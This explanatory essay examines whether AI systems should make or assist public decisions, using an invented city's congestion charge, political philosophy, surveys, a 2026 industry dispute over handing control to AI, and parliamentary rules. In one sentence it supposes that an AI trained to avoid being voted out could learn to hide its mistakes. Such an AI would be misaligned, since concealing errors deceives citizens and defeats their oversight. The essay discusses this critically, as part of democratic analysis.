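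Under this argument, a machine may draft a law as long as it doesn't decide whether the law passes. Legal experts told NPR that legislators often leave drafting to unelected staff, and that interest groups frequently write bills that lawmakers adopt with few or no changes. This practice is consistent with the argument because the drafts become law only when legislators pass them, as was true of the ordinance that ChatGPT wrote in Porto Alegre.

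The same objection applies to a legislator who passes a lobbyist's bill unread, but that is a poor reason to pass AI drafts unread more often. A slant in an AI draft may also be harder to spot, because a lobbyist usually has a client whose interests other people can name, while a language model's slant may serve nobody in particular.

Maggy Krell, a Democrat in the California Assembly, wants to write this limit into the state constitution. Her amendment, which she planned to introduce on 7 December 2026, would forbid AI from replacing human decisions in lawmaking but allow it for research and analysis. A law that broke the rule would be invalid. The amendment needs the approval of two-thirds of both houses and then of the voters. The law professor Ryan Calo told NPR that such rules must specify precisely what may not be used and by whom. Krell did not explain how anyone would establish that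 AI had replaced human judgement. A councillor who asks a chatbot for the best charge and votes for its answer has cast a valid vote but used little judgement of their own.

Politicians probably can't fix this by transferring their power. John Locke argued in his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) that a legislature holds its power by delegation from the people and so cannot transfer it to others. Many South Koreans seem to have taken a similar view in October 2026, when President Lee Jae Myung cited Google's Gemini to support letting the heads of investigative agencies attend cabinet meetings. Coglianese sums up the public's response as "We elected a president, not an algorithm."

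### Electing an AI

Locke's objection would not apply if the voters gave an AI the power themselves. *Synthetic political actors* examines AI-driven candidates and parties, whose promised advantages include responsiveness and neutrality. Citizens could also help write the rules the AI uses to decide. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* describes the claim that the result might count as democratically legitimate, even if it was morally mistaken, if everyone the system affects took part.

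Suppose the city holds a referendum after a long and open debate, and 60 percent vote to let an AI set the congestion charge for four years. The authorisation argument gives little reason to object to this, because the other 40 percent are in the same position as people who voted for the losing party in any election. A permanent transfer would be different, because today's voters would be giving away the votes of people who are still children.

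An accurate prediction cannot replace the vote either. Revel and Pénigaud recall Isaac Asimov's story *Franchise* (1955), in which a computer interviews one selected voter and then decides who should run the country for the next year. Even if the computer always predicted the election correctly, nobody would have authorised the winner. Similarly, if someone takes a friend's car without asking, the friend has not lent it, even if she would have agreed to. Revel and Pénigaud also doubt that there is anything definite to predict. In their view, a people has no single will apart from the procedures that express it, and preferences depend partly on the setting in which people form them.

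### Taking the power back

According to the argument from accountability, even after being granted public power, people should have to explain how they use it, and lose it if they use it badly. Lazar and Manuali say that language models, unlike human summarisers, cannot be held accountable for their errors.

One reply is to make the AI's mandate revocable. Suppose residents of the invented city can end it at any time by majority vote. In one way, this gives them more control than they have over a councillor, whom they judge every few years on hundreds of decisions at once. They could take the congestion charge away from the AI but let it keep timing the traffic lights.

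A revocable mandate lets people stop a bad decision maker from making more bad decisions, but it does less to prevent the first ones. A councillor who fears losing her seat may hesitate to charge night-shift carers, but an AI has no career to lose. Developers could train it to avoid being voted out, though, like some politicians, it might then learn to hide its mistakes.

Voters also need to know when to use their power. *Democracy, epistemic agency, and AI* argues that citizens need some control over how they form their political beliefs, or their votes mean little. If the AI that sets the charge also answers residents' questions about it, residents will be judging the AI partly on information it gave them.

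People also need something to replace the system with. Calo warns that lawmakers who depend on AI may never learn to write laws themselves. After ten years the city might have no officials who could run the charge without the system, and if only a few companies made good models, a new supplier's model might behave much like the old one. The right to withdraw the mandate would then be of little use.

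Removal is a blunt remedy when people make the decisions, too. *The Impoverished Publicness of Algorithmic Decision Making* cites two scandals over automated public decisions, Australia's Robodebt scheme and the childcare benefits affair in the Netherlands. The Dutch cabinet resigned over the benefits affair in January 2021, but the prime minister's party came first in the election two months later. Even so, there were ministers whom people could question and blame.

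A revocable mandate therefore addresses only half of the accountability argument. Voters can end the AI's rule if they can see what it does and people are still able to take over. But the city also has to name officials who will explain the AI's decisions and take the blame for them. Those officials must be able to overrule the AI, or they will be blamed for decisions they could not have changed.

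### An equal share of control

People in a democracy never have equal influence, since some hold office and others don't. Drawing on Robert Dahl, Niko Kolodny and others, Lazar and Manuali argue that democratic procedures still affirm everyone's equal standing, because all political power remains subject to a decision in which each citizen can have the same share. If an AI makes the final decision, citizens lose that share.

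A defender of AI could answer that AI would treat citizens more equally than the council does. The drivers' association can send a lobbyist to every meeting and the bus users can't, but an AI could give each resident's interests the same weight no matter who lobbied most. Nobody in the city would rank above anyone else, because all of them would be equally subject to the machine.

But the subjects of a fair-minded king are equal in that sense too. They are treated equally and have no power. The reply also depends on nobody controlling the AI. Somebody trains it, and somebody writes the instruction that sets how much a driver's £5 counts against a bus passenger's five minutes. Those people would have far more say over the charge than any other resident. Public control of the instructions would reduce this problem, but residents would then be making the political choice again, through whatever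 procedure they used to agree on the instructions.

### Reasons that the losers can check

Danaher's own argument, which concerns opacity, is roughly that coercive decisions are legitimate only if the people they bind can understand them and take part in making them. Some algorithms use factors too complex for people to understand, so the more a government relies on such algorithms, the less legitimate its decisions become. Danaher separates this problem from the more familiar worry that governments collect people's data in secret. A system could have everyone's consent to use their data and still reach decisions on grounds that no person can follow.

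Putting a person in charge doesn't remove the difficulty. Danaher borrows terms from the debate on military drones, in which a human is "in the loop" if the machine acts only on command and "on the loop" if a person can override it. Someone in either position may be unable to second-guess a system whose reasoning they can't follow. Danaher is pessimistic about both possible solutions. Refusing to use the algorithms would mean giving up their good results, and he doubts that people can be equipped to keep up with the algorithms.

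*The root of algocratic illegitimacy* (2025) objects that opacity is not wrong in itself. Human rulers who hide their reasons rule illegitimately because they violate the public's rights and their own obligations. Algorithms don't seem to have such obligations, so standards designed for human rulers may not apply to them. This objection would be strong if the algorithms governed alone. But in the invented city, the council chose to use the AI, and handing it a decision doesn't remove the council's duty to give residents its reasons.

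Lazar and Manuali connect openness with keeping the peace. If the charge passes by 16 votes to 14, the losers can count the hands and understand why they lost, so they have a reason to accept the result even if they hate it. They have no such reason if a language model weighs the arguments and settles on £6, because a second run might have produced £4, and somebody might have steered the model with hidden instructions. Lazar and Manuali think that a procedure for settling conflicts has to be fair, simple, secure, transparent and open to challenge, and that language models do not meet these criteria now and arguably never will.

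Human reasons can be opaque too. A councillor who talks about clean air may really want to please a donor. But her opponents can question her in public and compare her answer with how she voted last year. A language model will write a sensible reason for any charge on request, but that reason may have had no part in the choice. Researchers may eventually be able to read a model's actual reasons from its workings, which would remove much of Danaher's complaint. They would still have to explain those reasons in terms a suburban driver could follow and dispute.

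### Living under the rule and helping to make it

Robert Dahl, in *After the Revolution?* (1970), discussed the principle that everyone affected by a government's decisions should have a right to take part in that government. An AI will never pay the £5 or wait for a late bus. James Madison argued in *Federalist* No. 57 that one restraint on members of the US House of Representatives was that they and their friends had to live under the laws they passed.

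The principle raises problems for human government too. Commuters from neighbouring towns would pay the congestion charge without having a vote in the city, while a councillor who walks to work would never pay it. The principle also leaves open whether the decision maker must feel the effects. People usually want a judge with no stake in the case, so an AI's lack of a stake could be an advantage when it applies a rule that others have made. The principle is a stronger objection to an AI that shuts out the people who do have a stake.

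Taking part may also be good for people in itself. Lazar and Manuali trace this idea to Aristotle and conclude that nobody can develop civic virtue by delegating politics to an AI agent. Sætra adds that when citizens deliberate, they not only search for the best outcome but also meet, find each other puzzling, and become curious about why the other side thinks as it does. In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), John Stuart Mill imagined a despot of superhuman mental energy managing a people's affairs for them. He thought the people would become passive, because they would have no reason to think about matters they could not influence.

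Most people take little part in politics, and a carer who works nights may prefer to sleep than attend a hearing on road pricing. AI could help her take part by explaining the options or summarising a long debate, as Lazar and Manuali accept. People can also learn to argue and to give way in a union branch or a tenants' group, but these organisations practise politics partly because there are public decisions for them to influence. The argument counts against leaving citizens with nothing important to decide, though it doesn't require them to decide everything themselves.

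### What better AI would change

Some of these objections depend on what AI is like today, or on who owns it. Others would apply to an AI that was reliable, easy to understand and under public control:

| Argument | What better or more open AI could fix | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Authorisation | Nothing | An AI may not rule without a grant of power, or under one that lasts for ever |
| Accountability | Voters can't see its mistakes, or can choose only among a few companies' models | Only people can bear the blame |
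| Equal say | Its owners have more influence than other citizens | Citizens need an equal share in the final word |
| Public justification | Its real reasons are hidden, and repeated runs give different results | Somebody owes the losers an answer when they object |
| Being affected | It overlooks what a rule does to some people | The people a rule affects need a say in it |
| Taking part | It shuts out people who find politics difficult | Citizens lose the habit if AI makes most decisions |

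None of the six arguments rules out every decision by an AI. They give little reason to object if citizens authorise an AI to make limited decisions, can follow what it does, can cancel its mandate and can question the officials responsible for it. They do rule out, in principle, an AI that takes power without permission or holds it permanently.

Lazar and Manuali go further and would keep language models well away from formal democratic decisions. They see more promise in the informal public sphere, where citizens look for information, argue and hold leaders to account. Much of their case rests on the models' opacity, which could change as the technology does, so it doesn't seem to fully support a ban. But they also object, whatever the technology, that experiments with AI in deliberation spare people the pressures of real politics. They suspect almost any method would look good under those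 conditions.

### The dispute of November 2026

In late November 2026, the leaders of the largest AI companies argued in public about whether people should ever hand decisions to superintelligent AI, meaning systems far more capable than any human. On 25 November, Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some employees of Anthropic, which makes Claude, think humanity will safely hand over authority to such systems, and in many cases should. The article relies on unnamed people familiar with internal discussions. According to the article, supporters of this view argue that once AI can prevent disasters or cure diseases better than any person, refusing to hand over control becomes irrational, or even unethical. They draw a comparison with driving, arguing that if self-driving cars are statistically safer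 than human drivers, people should drive much less.

Mills also collected past remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In February, Amodei said of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. He has also said that in many cases people will want to stay in charge even if they make worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that Amodei has often argued for human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

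Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes", according to the Newsweek report *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026). He compared the question to old arguments about autocracy, and said that efficiency would not justify giving up self-determination even if a central authority could decide faster. Axios stood by its reporting.

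In his reply, Amodei distinguishes between governing society and completing a task. He called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea", Constantin (2026) reports in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*. For tasks such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software from start to finish, he thinks more autonomy for AI is clearly desirable in many cases and will save many lives, according to Mills (2026) in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*. But he would consider limits on AI that builds the next generation of AI with too little supervision, and on uses that threaten severe job losses.

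Other executives also supported human control. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said he wanted people to have agency over the future, and he too called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". He and Amodei largely agree on who should govern. Amodei accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products, and Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, agreed with him on that point.

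Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, disputes a different view in *The Silent Consensus* (2026), an essay adapted from his Harvard lecture that gives his own views and not necessarily the company's. He told the audience that many people in the industry expect AI to take over institutions because they think it inevitable, not because they think it good, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). Ball rejects this and says they have overestimated how quickly AI displaces people, though he concedes that he could be wrong. If companies run by AI began to beat those run by people, he said, "many foundational tenets of liberalism" might have to go. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes an unnamed AI developer who would not choose rule by a benevolent AI but thinks it better than everyone dying.

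Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, disputes Amodei's reply, arguing that it is reasonable to infer support for a handover from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. In a 2024 essay, Amodei described an economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in humans, perhaps following human values. This fits the distinction poorly, because deciding who gets what is a large part of governing. But he presented it as one possible future, and his November statement is more direct evidence of what he now supports.

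The comparison with self-driving cars is weaker than it looks. Passengers choose where to go and can get out, and nearly everyone agrees that fewer crashes are better. A law binds even people who never agreed to it, and people often disagree about what it should achieve. The comparison works better for flood warnings, where nearly everyone wants the same result and an AI might judge the danger sooner than officials could. Even then, a law would have to give the AI the power to order people out of their homes.

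Amodei's distinction is sound, but a single job can fall on both sides of it. Suppose the council votes to cut peak traffic by 15 percent and lets an AI set the charge each hour, between £2 and £8. Setting the charge looks like a task, because the councillors chose the aim. The AI then finds that the cheapest way to reach the target is to charge £8 at seven in the morning, when night-shift carers are driving home. The council has unintentionally let the AI decide who bears the cost. The council could take that decision back by writing the carers' exemption into the AI's instructions, but only if a councillor thought of it or a carer complained.

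## What citizens accept from AI in public decisions

The arguments for leaving political decisions to people would still apply even if every resident of the invented city were happy for an AI to set the congestion charge. Whether residents would be happy is a separate question, which researchers study with surveys and experiments. A decision has perceived legitimacy when people believe they have reason to accept it, and they can be mistaken. Residents might accept the charge because they never found out that the council threw away half the consultation replies. A false rumour that a chatbot had invented the summary could also turn them against the charge, even if the council had read every reply.

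The officials running the process have to care about both whether it is fair and whether residents accept it. Residents who distrust it may not reply to the consultation, and some may refuse to pay. But a council that cares only about acceptance might choose good publicity over a fair procedure if publicity is cheaper.

### Help with deciding

The Collective Intelligence Project, or CIP, an organisation that works on AI and public participation, surveyed 1,103 people in 69 countries in 2026. Their support fell steeply as the AI's role grew:

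| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Would be readier to join in a community decision after getting an AI report on what it would mean for their household | 77.2% |
| Would most like an AI to help them understand the issues while they decide | 49.7% |
| Want AI to look for common ground "whenever it might be useful" | 38.0% |
| Would let an AI represent their arguments | 26.6% |
| Would make common ground identified by AI the basis for new policy or rules | 13.5% |
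| Would be comfortable with an AI attending a meeting in their place | 9.5% |
| Would most like an AI to decide on their behalf | 3.7% |

CIP also asked people to suppose that AI decides more accurately than humans. Even then, 65.8 percent said it should never decide the rules everyone lives under, and 70.6 percent said it should never set a criminal sentence. At least 45 percent of every demographic group agreed that humans should decide because they are the ones affected. These answers suggest that more accurate AI alone would not persuade most people to let it make such decisions, although some may still have been picturing an AI that makes mistakes.

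People also seem to separate the quality of a decision from the right to make it. While 36.6 percent agreed that AI could make better decisions for them than their elected representatives, only about a tenth as many wanted it to decide. But only 8.4 percent chose to have a human decide on their behalf, which is roughly what a city council does. The low figure for AI therefore partly reflects a wish to take part in decisions.

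CIP's summary paraphrases most of the questions and doesn't list all the possible answers. The 13.5 percent may be the share who picked one use of common ground out of several, so the other 86.5 percent didn't necessarily object to it. CIP says the survey is not a nationally representative poll. It recruited participants through Prolific, a website for paid studies, and 67 percent of them were under 35. If people who spend a lot of time online are more comfortable with AI, the city's older residents may want less help from it than these figures suggest.

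### Politicians, AI or both

An experiment from before the chatbot era compared three ways of making the same decision. *Artificial Intelligence for EU Decision-Making* (2020) reports on 572 members of a German online panel, who in April 2019 read a short text about how the European Union divides its annual budget. In one version politicians decided, in another an AI system decided alone, and in the third the AI proposed a budget and politicians passed it. Everyone saw the same chart of the same budget. The table shows how ratings on five-point scales differed from those for politicians alone:

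| Judgement | AI alone | AI proposes, politicians decide |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens had a say | −0.49 | −0.26 |
| The process was fair and appropriate | −0.35 | No clear difference |
| The budget would achieve its goals | −0.22 | No clear difference |
| The decision was acceptable | −0.35 | No clear difference |

People expected the same budget to achieve less when an AI alone had chosen it, so a council can't assume that good results will win residents over. People rated a mix of AI and politicians about as well as politicians alone, except that they felt it gave citizens less of a say. Politicians alone had averaged only 1.90 out of 5 on that measure. The panel's members were volunteers and did not represent the German population.

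Another way to mix the two is to give AI a share of the votes. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) cites a 2024 study which found that more than 60 percent of people would approve of giving AI 25 percent of the weight in decisions and politicians 75 percent.

A quarter of the weight could make an AI decisive in the invented city. The council has 30 members, so the AI would have 10 votes out of 40. The Civic Party and the Suburban Alliance have 15 each, and passing anything would take 21. Either party could pass a measure with the AI's support, so neither could block the other any more. Whenever the parties disagreed, the AI would decide the outcome. Many people who approve of the 25 percent may not expect this.

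### Who stays away

AI may also put people off taking part in public discussions. *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2025) describes an experiment with 1,850 people, chosen to match Germany's adult population. Each person read descriptions of six tasks involved in running a public discussion, such as summarising contributions or checking facts. The researchers randomly attributed three of the tasks to AI and three to humans. After each task, people rated how interested they would be in joining such a discussion and how good they expected the discussion to be.

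Interest averaged 3.95. When AI did the task, interest was 0.30 points lower and expected quality was 0.29 points lower. The difference in interest is small compared with the variation in people's answers, at about 0.15 standard deviations.

The penalty varied widely between people, though. It was small or absent among those who saw many benefits or few risks in AI, and among those who thought that AI could develop a personality or a sense of morals. It grew by about 0.13 for each point by which someone rated AI's risks above the average, so at two points above average it would be 0.30 + 2 × 0.13, or 0.56. Attitudes to technology in general made no detectable difference. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch warn of a new divide in participation that doesn't follow familiar ones, such as education.

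This could distort the city's consultation. A driver who distrusts AI may also dislike the cameras that would enforce the charge. If many people like her stay away, the replies will overstate support for the charge. The officials might never notice, because the people who took part could still match the city in age, income and education.

Summarising and organising arguments were among the tasks people least wanted AI to do, though they are among its main uses in consultations. People were about as happy with AI as with humans for fact-checking, although Jungherr and Rauchfleisch thought AI less suited to that. This comparison of tasks was exploratory, but it suggests that public comfort is a poor guide to which tasks AI does reliably.

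The German study's results and the Habermas Machine's can both be true, even though the machine's participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators. These participants had already agreed to take part, so their ratings can't show how many others an AI mediator would have put off. Sharoff points out that the German study didn't test any AI output. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch accept that experience might make people more supportive, but reply that most people who get an invitation won't have had that experience.

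### Accepting a defeat

A decision's legitimacy matters most to the people who lose. Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Collective Decisions*, tested whether AI could help losers accept a result by letting them hear from others. In the study, 181 people in the United States voted on three proposals, including a minimum wage of $30 an hour. Before voting, about half of them spoke with an AI interviewer for 45 minutes about their lives and views.

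After voting on each proposal, about half of the participants explored a map of the people the AI had interviewed. The AI placed each person by their predicted support for the proposal and by how relevant their experience was. Participants could click on a person to hear parts of the recorded interview. On average, they opened four profiles and listened to about six minutes of audio. Everyone then read the result, which always went against their vote.

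People who had seen the map understood the decision better, by 0.77 standard deviations, and trusted it more, by 0.71. They also seemed more willing to abide by it (0.34), though this effect was less certain. Their support for the policies did not measurably change, but greater acceptance without greater agreement would be enough for a council that needs residents to live with a compromise.

The AI interview made people feel more heard, but it didn't raise their trust. Among those who had been interviewed, the map's effect on trust was only 0.18 (0.71 − 0.53). Fulay and colleagues suggest that these people felt more invested in the process and so reacted worse to losing. If so, a city that asks residents for an hour of their time can expect more anger from those it overrules.

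The experiment also shows how easily people can come to trust a made-up result. The recordings were real, but the results were simulated, and the researchers chose which people to put on the map so that their average support matched the announced result. Supporters of the $30 wage saw a crowd that mostly opposed it, while opponents saw a crowd that mostly wanted it. This was a sensible way to study how people react to losing, but it means that the map raised people's trust in decisions that no group had made. One participant's doubts about the vote faded when they heard their own recording.

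A council could use the same display to win support for a decision it had already made. The comparison group saw little more than the result and a brief reason for it, so a good written explanation might have raised trust nearly as much as the display did.

### The president who asked Gemini

A dispute in South Korea shows what can happen when a politician openly cites AI to support a real decision. On 20 October 2026, the head of the new Serious Crimes Investigation Agency attended a cabinet meeting led by President Lee Jae Myung. Opposition politicians objected that the agency might have to investigate the president or his ministers. The next day, Lee posted answers from Google's chatbot on X under the heading "I asked Gemini". According to these answers, keeping the agency's head out of cabinet meetings contradicted the law that places the agency under the president's authority.

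Lee's opponents then asked Gemini themselves, as Yi (2026) recounts in *Why Gemini is at the center of Korean politics*. One told a parliamentary audit that, according to Gemini's answer, regular attendance was inappropriate. Another, Na Kyung-won, shared an answer that described a threat to neutral investigations, and accused Lee of getting "a biased answer through a biased question". The leader of the main opposition party reported another answer, in favor of resuming Lee's suspended criminal trials. Lee Jun-seok, a former leader of a smaller party, asked why the country shouldn't simply replace the president with Gemini.

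Lee's office replied that he had only checked facts about the law and had not asked AI how to govern. That distinction is reasonable, but the answer he published also dismissed the opposing view as "sophistry", according to the newspaper Segye Ilbo (이, 2026, *국정현안 ‘AI답변’ 근거 삼은 李대통령… 적절성 지적*). The paper also reported the objection that he should have relied on an official legal review, not a private company's chatbot. The law may well put the agency under the president, but that doesn't settle whether its head should sit in his cabinet meetings.

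NPR described the response as a public backlash, but the critics Yi quotes are politicians, most of whom had their own reasons to attack Lee. Polls show no clear damage. Gallup Korea put his approval at 39 percent on 16 October, according to The Korea Times' *President Lee's approval rating rises after dipping to lowest level* (2026). After a brief rise, it was back at 39 percent two weeks later, according to The Korea Herald's *Lee's approval rating falls back to 39%* (2026). In another poll, his approval rose from 44 to 46 percent in the week after the post, according to The Korea Times' *Lee's approval rating rises to 46%* (2026). These polls measured his overall popularity, so many people could have disliked the post without changing their answer.

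Politicians may still learn from the episode to keep quiet about using AI. Han (2026), in *Lee showed how he uses AI. Trump isn't telling*, contrasts Lee with President Donald Trump, who said he uses AI but, when a reporter asked how, replied "I don't want to tell you that". Unlike Trump, Lee gave his critics something to check and argue with. If openness brings only criticism, leaders will show the public less of how they use these tools.

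### Acceptance that may not last

Most of this evidence comes from people imagining a system they have never used, and their views can change quickly. Baumann, Urman and colleagues (2025), in *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*, surveyed about 1,500 Swiss residents in early 2022 and a similar number in the summer of 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. Across a range of decisions, the share who found AI "not acceptable at all" rose from 23 to 30 percent, and support for leaving decisions entirely to humans rose from 18 to 26 percent. Other events in those 17 months may have contributed, but the shift is large enough that any older survey is a poor guide to current views. In Tama City, near Tokyo, support for an "AI mayor" fell in later elections, according to *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*. CIP expects, however, that people may become more willing to delegate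 to AI.

Acceptance may also depend little on the system itself. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, cites a study in Thailand in which trust in government AI depended largely on trust in the government. Residents who trust their council might therefore accept a tool that loses a tenth of the replies, while others might reject a tool that works well because they distrust the council. In a Belgian experiment that the review describes, general information about ethical AI did little to change people's trust, so a page on the city's website promising responsible AI would probably have little effect either.

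The city could find out more by asking the same residents several times. Officials would ask whether they accept the AI summary of the consultation, then show them how it works, including a reply it got wrong, and ask again. If support collapses, the earlier acceptance depended on not knowing these things. Officials should ask once more after the council's vote, because people judge a process partly by whether they won. One participant in Fulay and colleagues' study said that when a vote went their way, "they must have listened". Officials should also telephone some residents who ignored the consultation, since a survey of those who took part would miss anyone who stayed away because of the AI.

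## Deciding which steps to give to AI and which to reserve

Most people in the surveys would accept AI that helps them decide but not AI that decides for them. The council in the invented city needs a more exact rule, because it is hard to say whether software that groups similar amendments so councillors can vote on them faster is helping or deciding.

### Support and judgment

The legal scholar Mauro Zamboni separates two functions of lawmaking, epistemic support and legislative judgment (article summarised in Legal Theory Blog's *Zamboni on Artificial Intelligence in Legislative Governance*, 2026). Epistemic support means gathering, sorting, comparing and explaining information for those who decide. Legislative judgment means choosing the law's aims, weighing competing interests, justifying the choice in public and answering for it. Zamboni thinks that AI can greatly strengthen epistemic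 support, but that legislative judgment should stay with institutions that have democratic authority.

He applies the same division after the vote. Suppose the congestion charge cuts peak traffic by 12 percent, short of the 15 percent the council had hoped for, but the air is much cleaner. AI can report both results, but people must judge whether the charge has succeeded.

Zamboni also argues that laws create a new future, while AI's knowledge depends on the past. Rangone and Megale (2025) similarly warn in *Risks Without Rights?* that an AI that relies on historical data may underestimate new risks and assume that people will always behave as they used to. This is a good reason to be careful with a traffic forecast, but a weaker reason to reserve the final choice for councillors, because officials also learn from the past and AI may come to forecast better than they do. The stronger reason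 is that voters gave councillors the power to decide, and better forecasts would not change that.

### Where support already contains judgment

Some tasks look like support but settle a political question on the way. Rangone and Megale sort the uses of AI in lawmaking by how close they come to the decision:

| Group | Examples |
|---|---|
| Core | Drafting law, finding rules to repeal, analysing consultation replies |
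| Quasi-core | Grouping similar amendments, assessing the impact of a proposal |
| Ancillary | Transcribing debates, translating, summarising proposals for meetings |

Grouping amendments can change what members get to vote on. Italy and Brazil both use AI to do this, and Italy's parliament designs its tools to support members' decisions rather than replace them, according to Policy Circle's *Can artificial intelligence strengthen democracy?* Suppose one amendment exempts carers travelling "to or from a night shift" and another exempts carers travelling "to a night shift". Software might treat them as duplicates and put only the second to a vote. A carer who lives in the centre and drives home at seven in the morning would then pay £5 a day.

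Ranking options can also hide a judgment inside a number. Suppose option A saves residents 300,000 hours a year and prevents one death from air pollution, while option B saves 200,000 hours and prevents two deaths. If analysts value an hour at £12, A's time savings are worth £3.6 million and B's £2.4 million.

| Value of preventing one death | Option A | Option B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| £1 million | £4.6 million | £4.4 million | A |
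| £2 million | £5.6 million | £6.4 million | B |

Rangone and Megale point out that technicians make many choices about value during an impact assessment, and would instead have people tell the AI how to value things like human life and air quality. In the city, the AI could calculate that the ranking changes at £1.2 million and show this to the councillors, but the councillors should choose the value.

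The baseline needs the same treatment, since the choice of baseline can determine whether a charge appears to cut traffic by 1 percent or 10 percent. A summary of objections needs it too. If the summary has room for only five objections, somebody has to decide whether to include the most common ones or the ones from people who would lose the most.

Bresciani (2025) objects that people hold AI to a standard they don't apply to human experts, who can also be biased and hard to follow. He considers AI's contributions constitutionally neutral as long as they remain open to public debate. He adds that AI could make technical debates more democratic by giving more people access to specialist knowledge. That access would help a councillor with no economist on her staff challenge the traffic model. But councillors can debate a baseline only if they know that somebody chose it. His condition therefore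 requires the city to publish these choices, whether a person or a machine made them.

Officials can find the value judgments hidden in a task by asking whether two councillors who agreed on every fact might still want different answers. The two would agree on whether a cited law exists, but they might disagree about how much preventing a death is worth. Councillors should first settle the parts of the task on which they might disagree this way, and AI can then do the rest.

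### Five questions for each step

The council could put five questions to every step:

1. Does the step set aims or trade one group's interests against another's? If it does, elected councillors should make the choice. AI can show them what each choice would do.
2. Does it bind people? A person or body with the legal power to bind them then has to take the step, even if AI prepared it.
3. Can the city reverse it? If not, people should check the work beforehand. Officials can correct a wrong summary in a day, but not after the council has voted on it and signed a contract for cameras.
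4. Can somebody check the output? If nobody can, the city should treat it as a suggestion and not rely on it.
5. Who answers for it? If the city can't name a person with the authority to change the result, it shouldn't start the step.

The council shouldn't add up the answers as a score. The amount of the charge is easy to check and the council could change it next month, but it still determines who pays, so the councillors should set it.

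Here is the test applied to the whole process:

| Step | AI's role | Human role | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the consultation question | Suggests neutral wordings | Councillors approve one | The question affects which interests come up |
| Summarising replies | Sorts and summarises them | Officials check samples and unusual replies, and a named official signs the summary | Officials can check it, but a lost objection is hard to recover after the vote |
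| Setting aims, baseline and criteria | Shows how each choice changes the results | Councillors choose in public | This trades one group's interests against another's |
| Listing options | Proposes as many as possible | Officials check law and cost, and councillors can restore a dropped option | The list binds nobody and is easy to change |
| Estimating effects | Sets up the traffic model and explains the results | Analysts check the figures and answer for them | Analysts can compare the figures with real traffic counts |
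| Finding common ground among residents | Drafts statements and predicts rankings | Councillors choose the aggregation rule, and residents vote | The rule affects whose view prevails |
| Negotiating | Searches for packages that both parties might accept | Party negotiators make, accept or refuse offers | Each deal has losers, and the parties answer to voters |
| Drafting the bylaw | Writes a first draft and lists open choices | The negotiators settle the choices, and a lawyer answers for the text | The text will bind people |
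| Checking the draft | Suggests awkward test cases, while ordinary software checks references | A clerk corrects errors, and officials decide the cases | Most errors are easy to confirm |
| Giving notice and holding hearings | Translates the bylaw and answers questions about it | Councillors hear objections and reply | People whom the charge will bind need an answer from those with power to change it |
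| Voting | None | Each councillor votes | The vote binds everyone |
| Starting the charge | Reports which evening buses are running | A named transport official certifies the start | Drivers owe money from that day |
| Issuing penalty notices | Reads number plates and finds unpaid charges | Staff check doubtful matches, and a named official answers for the notices | A notice binds one person, but the city can cancel it |
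| Deciding appeals | Gathers the documents | An official who did not issue the notice decides and gives reasons | The driver needs someone who can hear her side and overturn the notice |
| Reviewing the charge after a year | Compares the results with the forecast | Councillors keep, change or end the charge | What counts as success is a political choice |

Certifying the start date can require judgment. If three of the four promised evening routes are running, somebody has to decide whether that is enough. The negotiators could avoid this decision by writing the required number of routes into the bylaw.

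Issuing penalty notices is the step the city is most likely to hand over almost completely to AI, but even there, small error rates matter. If 50,000 cars enter at peak hours each day and the cameras misread one plate in a thousand, that is 50 errors a day. Some of the misread numbers will match the plates of people who never drove into the centre. The city can refund these people, but only after they notice the mistake and appeal.

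### Should the line move as AI improves?

Mark Egge, who spoke at a conference of US state legislators in July 2026, argued that requiring human review of everything is becoming outdated. He would match the amount of review to the stakes. Rey takes this to mean that as AI systems build a track record, fewer decisions will need human review each year.

A framework from the POPVOX Foundation, a US nonprofit that works with legislatures, would permanently reserve voting, signing, and authenticating the official record for people. AI could assist more over time with drafting and with monitoring how the government applies the law, depending on the stakes.

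Both positions are consistent with the five questions, but they apply to different steps. If the cameras went a year with almost no errors, the city could check fewer plates, because a good record is evidence that an AI's output is reliable. It isn't evidence that anyone authorised the AI to set the charge. The council can therefore reduce its checking as AI improves and still make all of its own decisions.

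### Rules in parliaments

Chile's Chamber of Deputies requires a colour-coded declaration of AI involvement on every institutional document. A fully automated document loses its institutional value and can't be cited as an official source, however good it is. The rule is simple to apply if people declare their AI use honestly, but it depends on how a document was made, not on what it decides. An AI-generated list of meeting times would seem to lose its status, while a lawmaker could let AI shape a policy, edit the text a little and keep the document official.

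According to Stanciuc, the European Parliament is preparing rules based on the principles that users should be open about using AI, keep sensitive files out of public tools, and check all work before it goes out. Staff have had to label AI-assisted work since 2024, but members can still table amendments and questions or give speeches without disclosing that AI helped. To bind members, the Parliament may have to change its rules of procedure, and the change would have to go through its constitutional affairs committee.

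Parliament officials have described a stricter division of work than these principles require. The secretary-general, Alessandro Chiocchetti, said that drafting and reviewing laws must remain the members' job, though AI can help staff sort thousands of amendments. Under the three principles, a member could apparently have AI write an amendment if the member then checked it and disclosed the use of AI. That may be right for the wording, but the principles don't establish who chose the amendment's aim.

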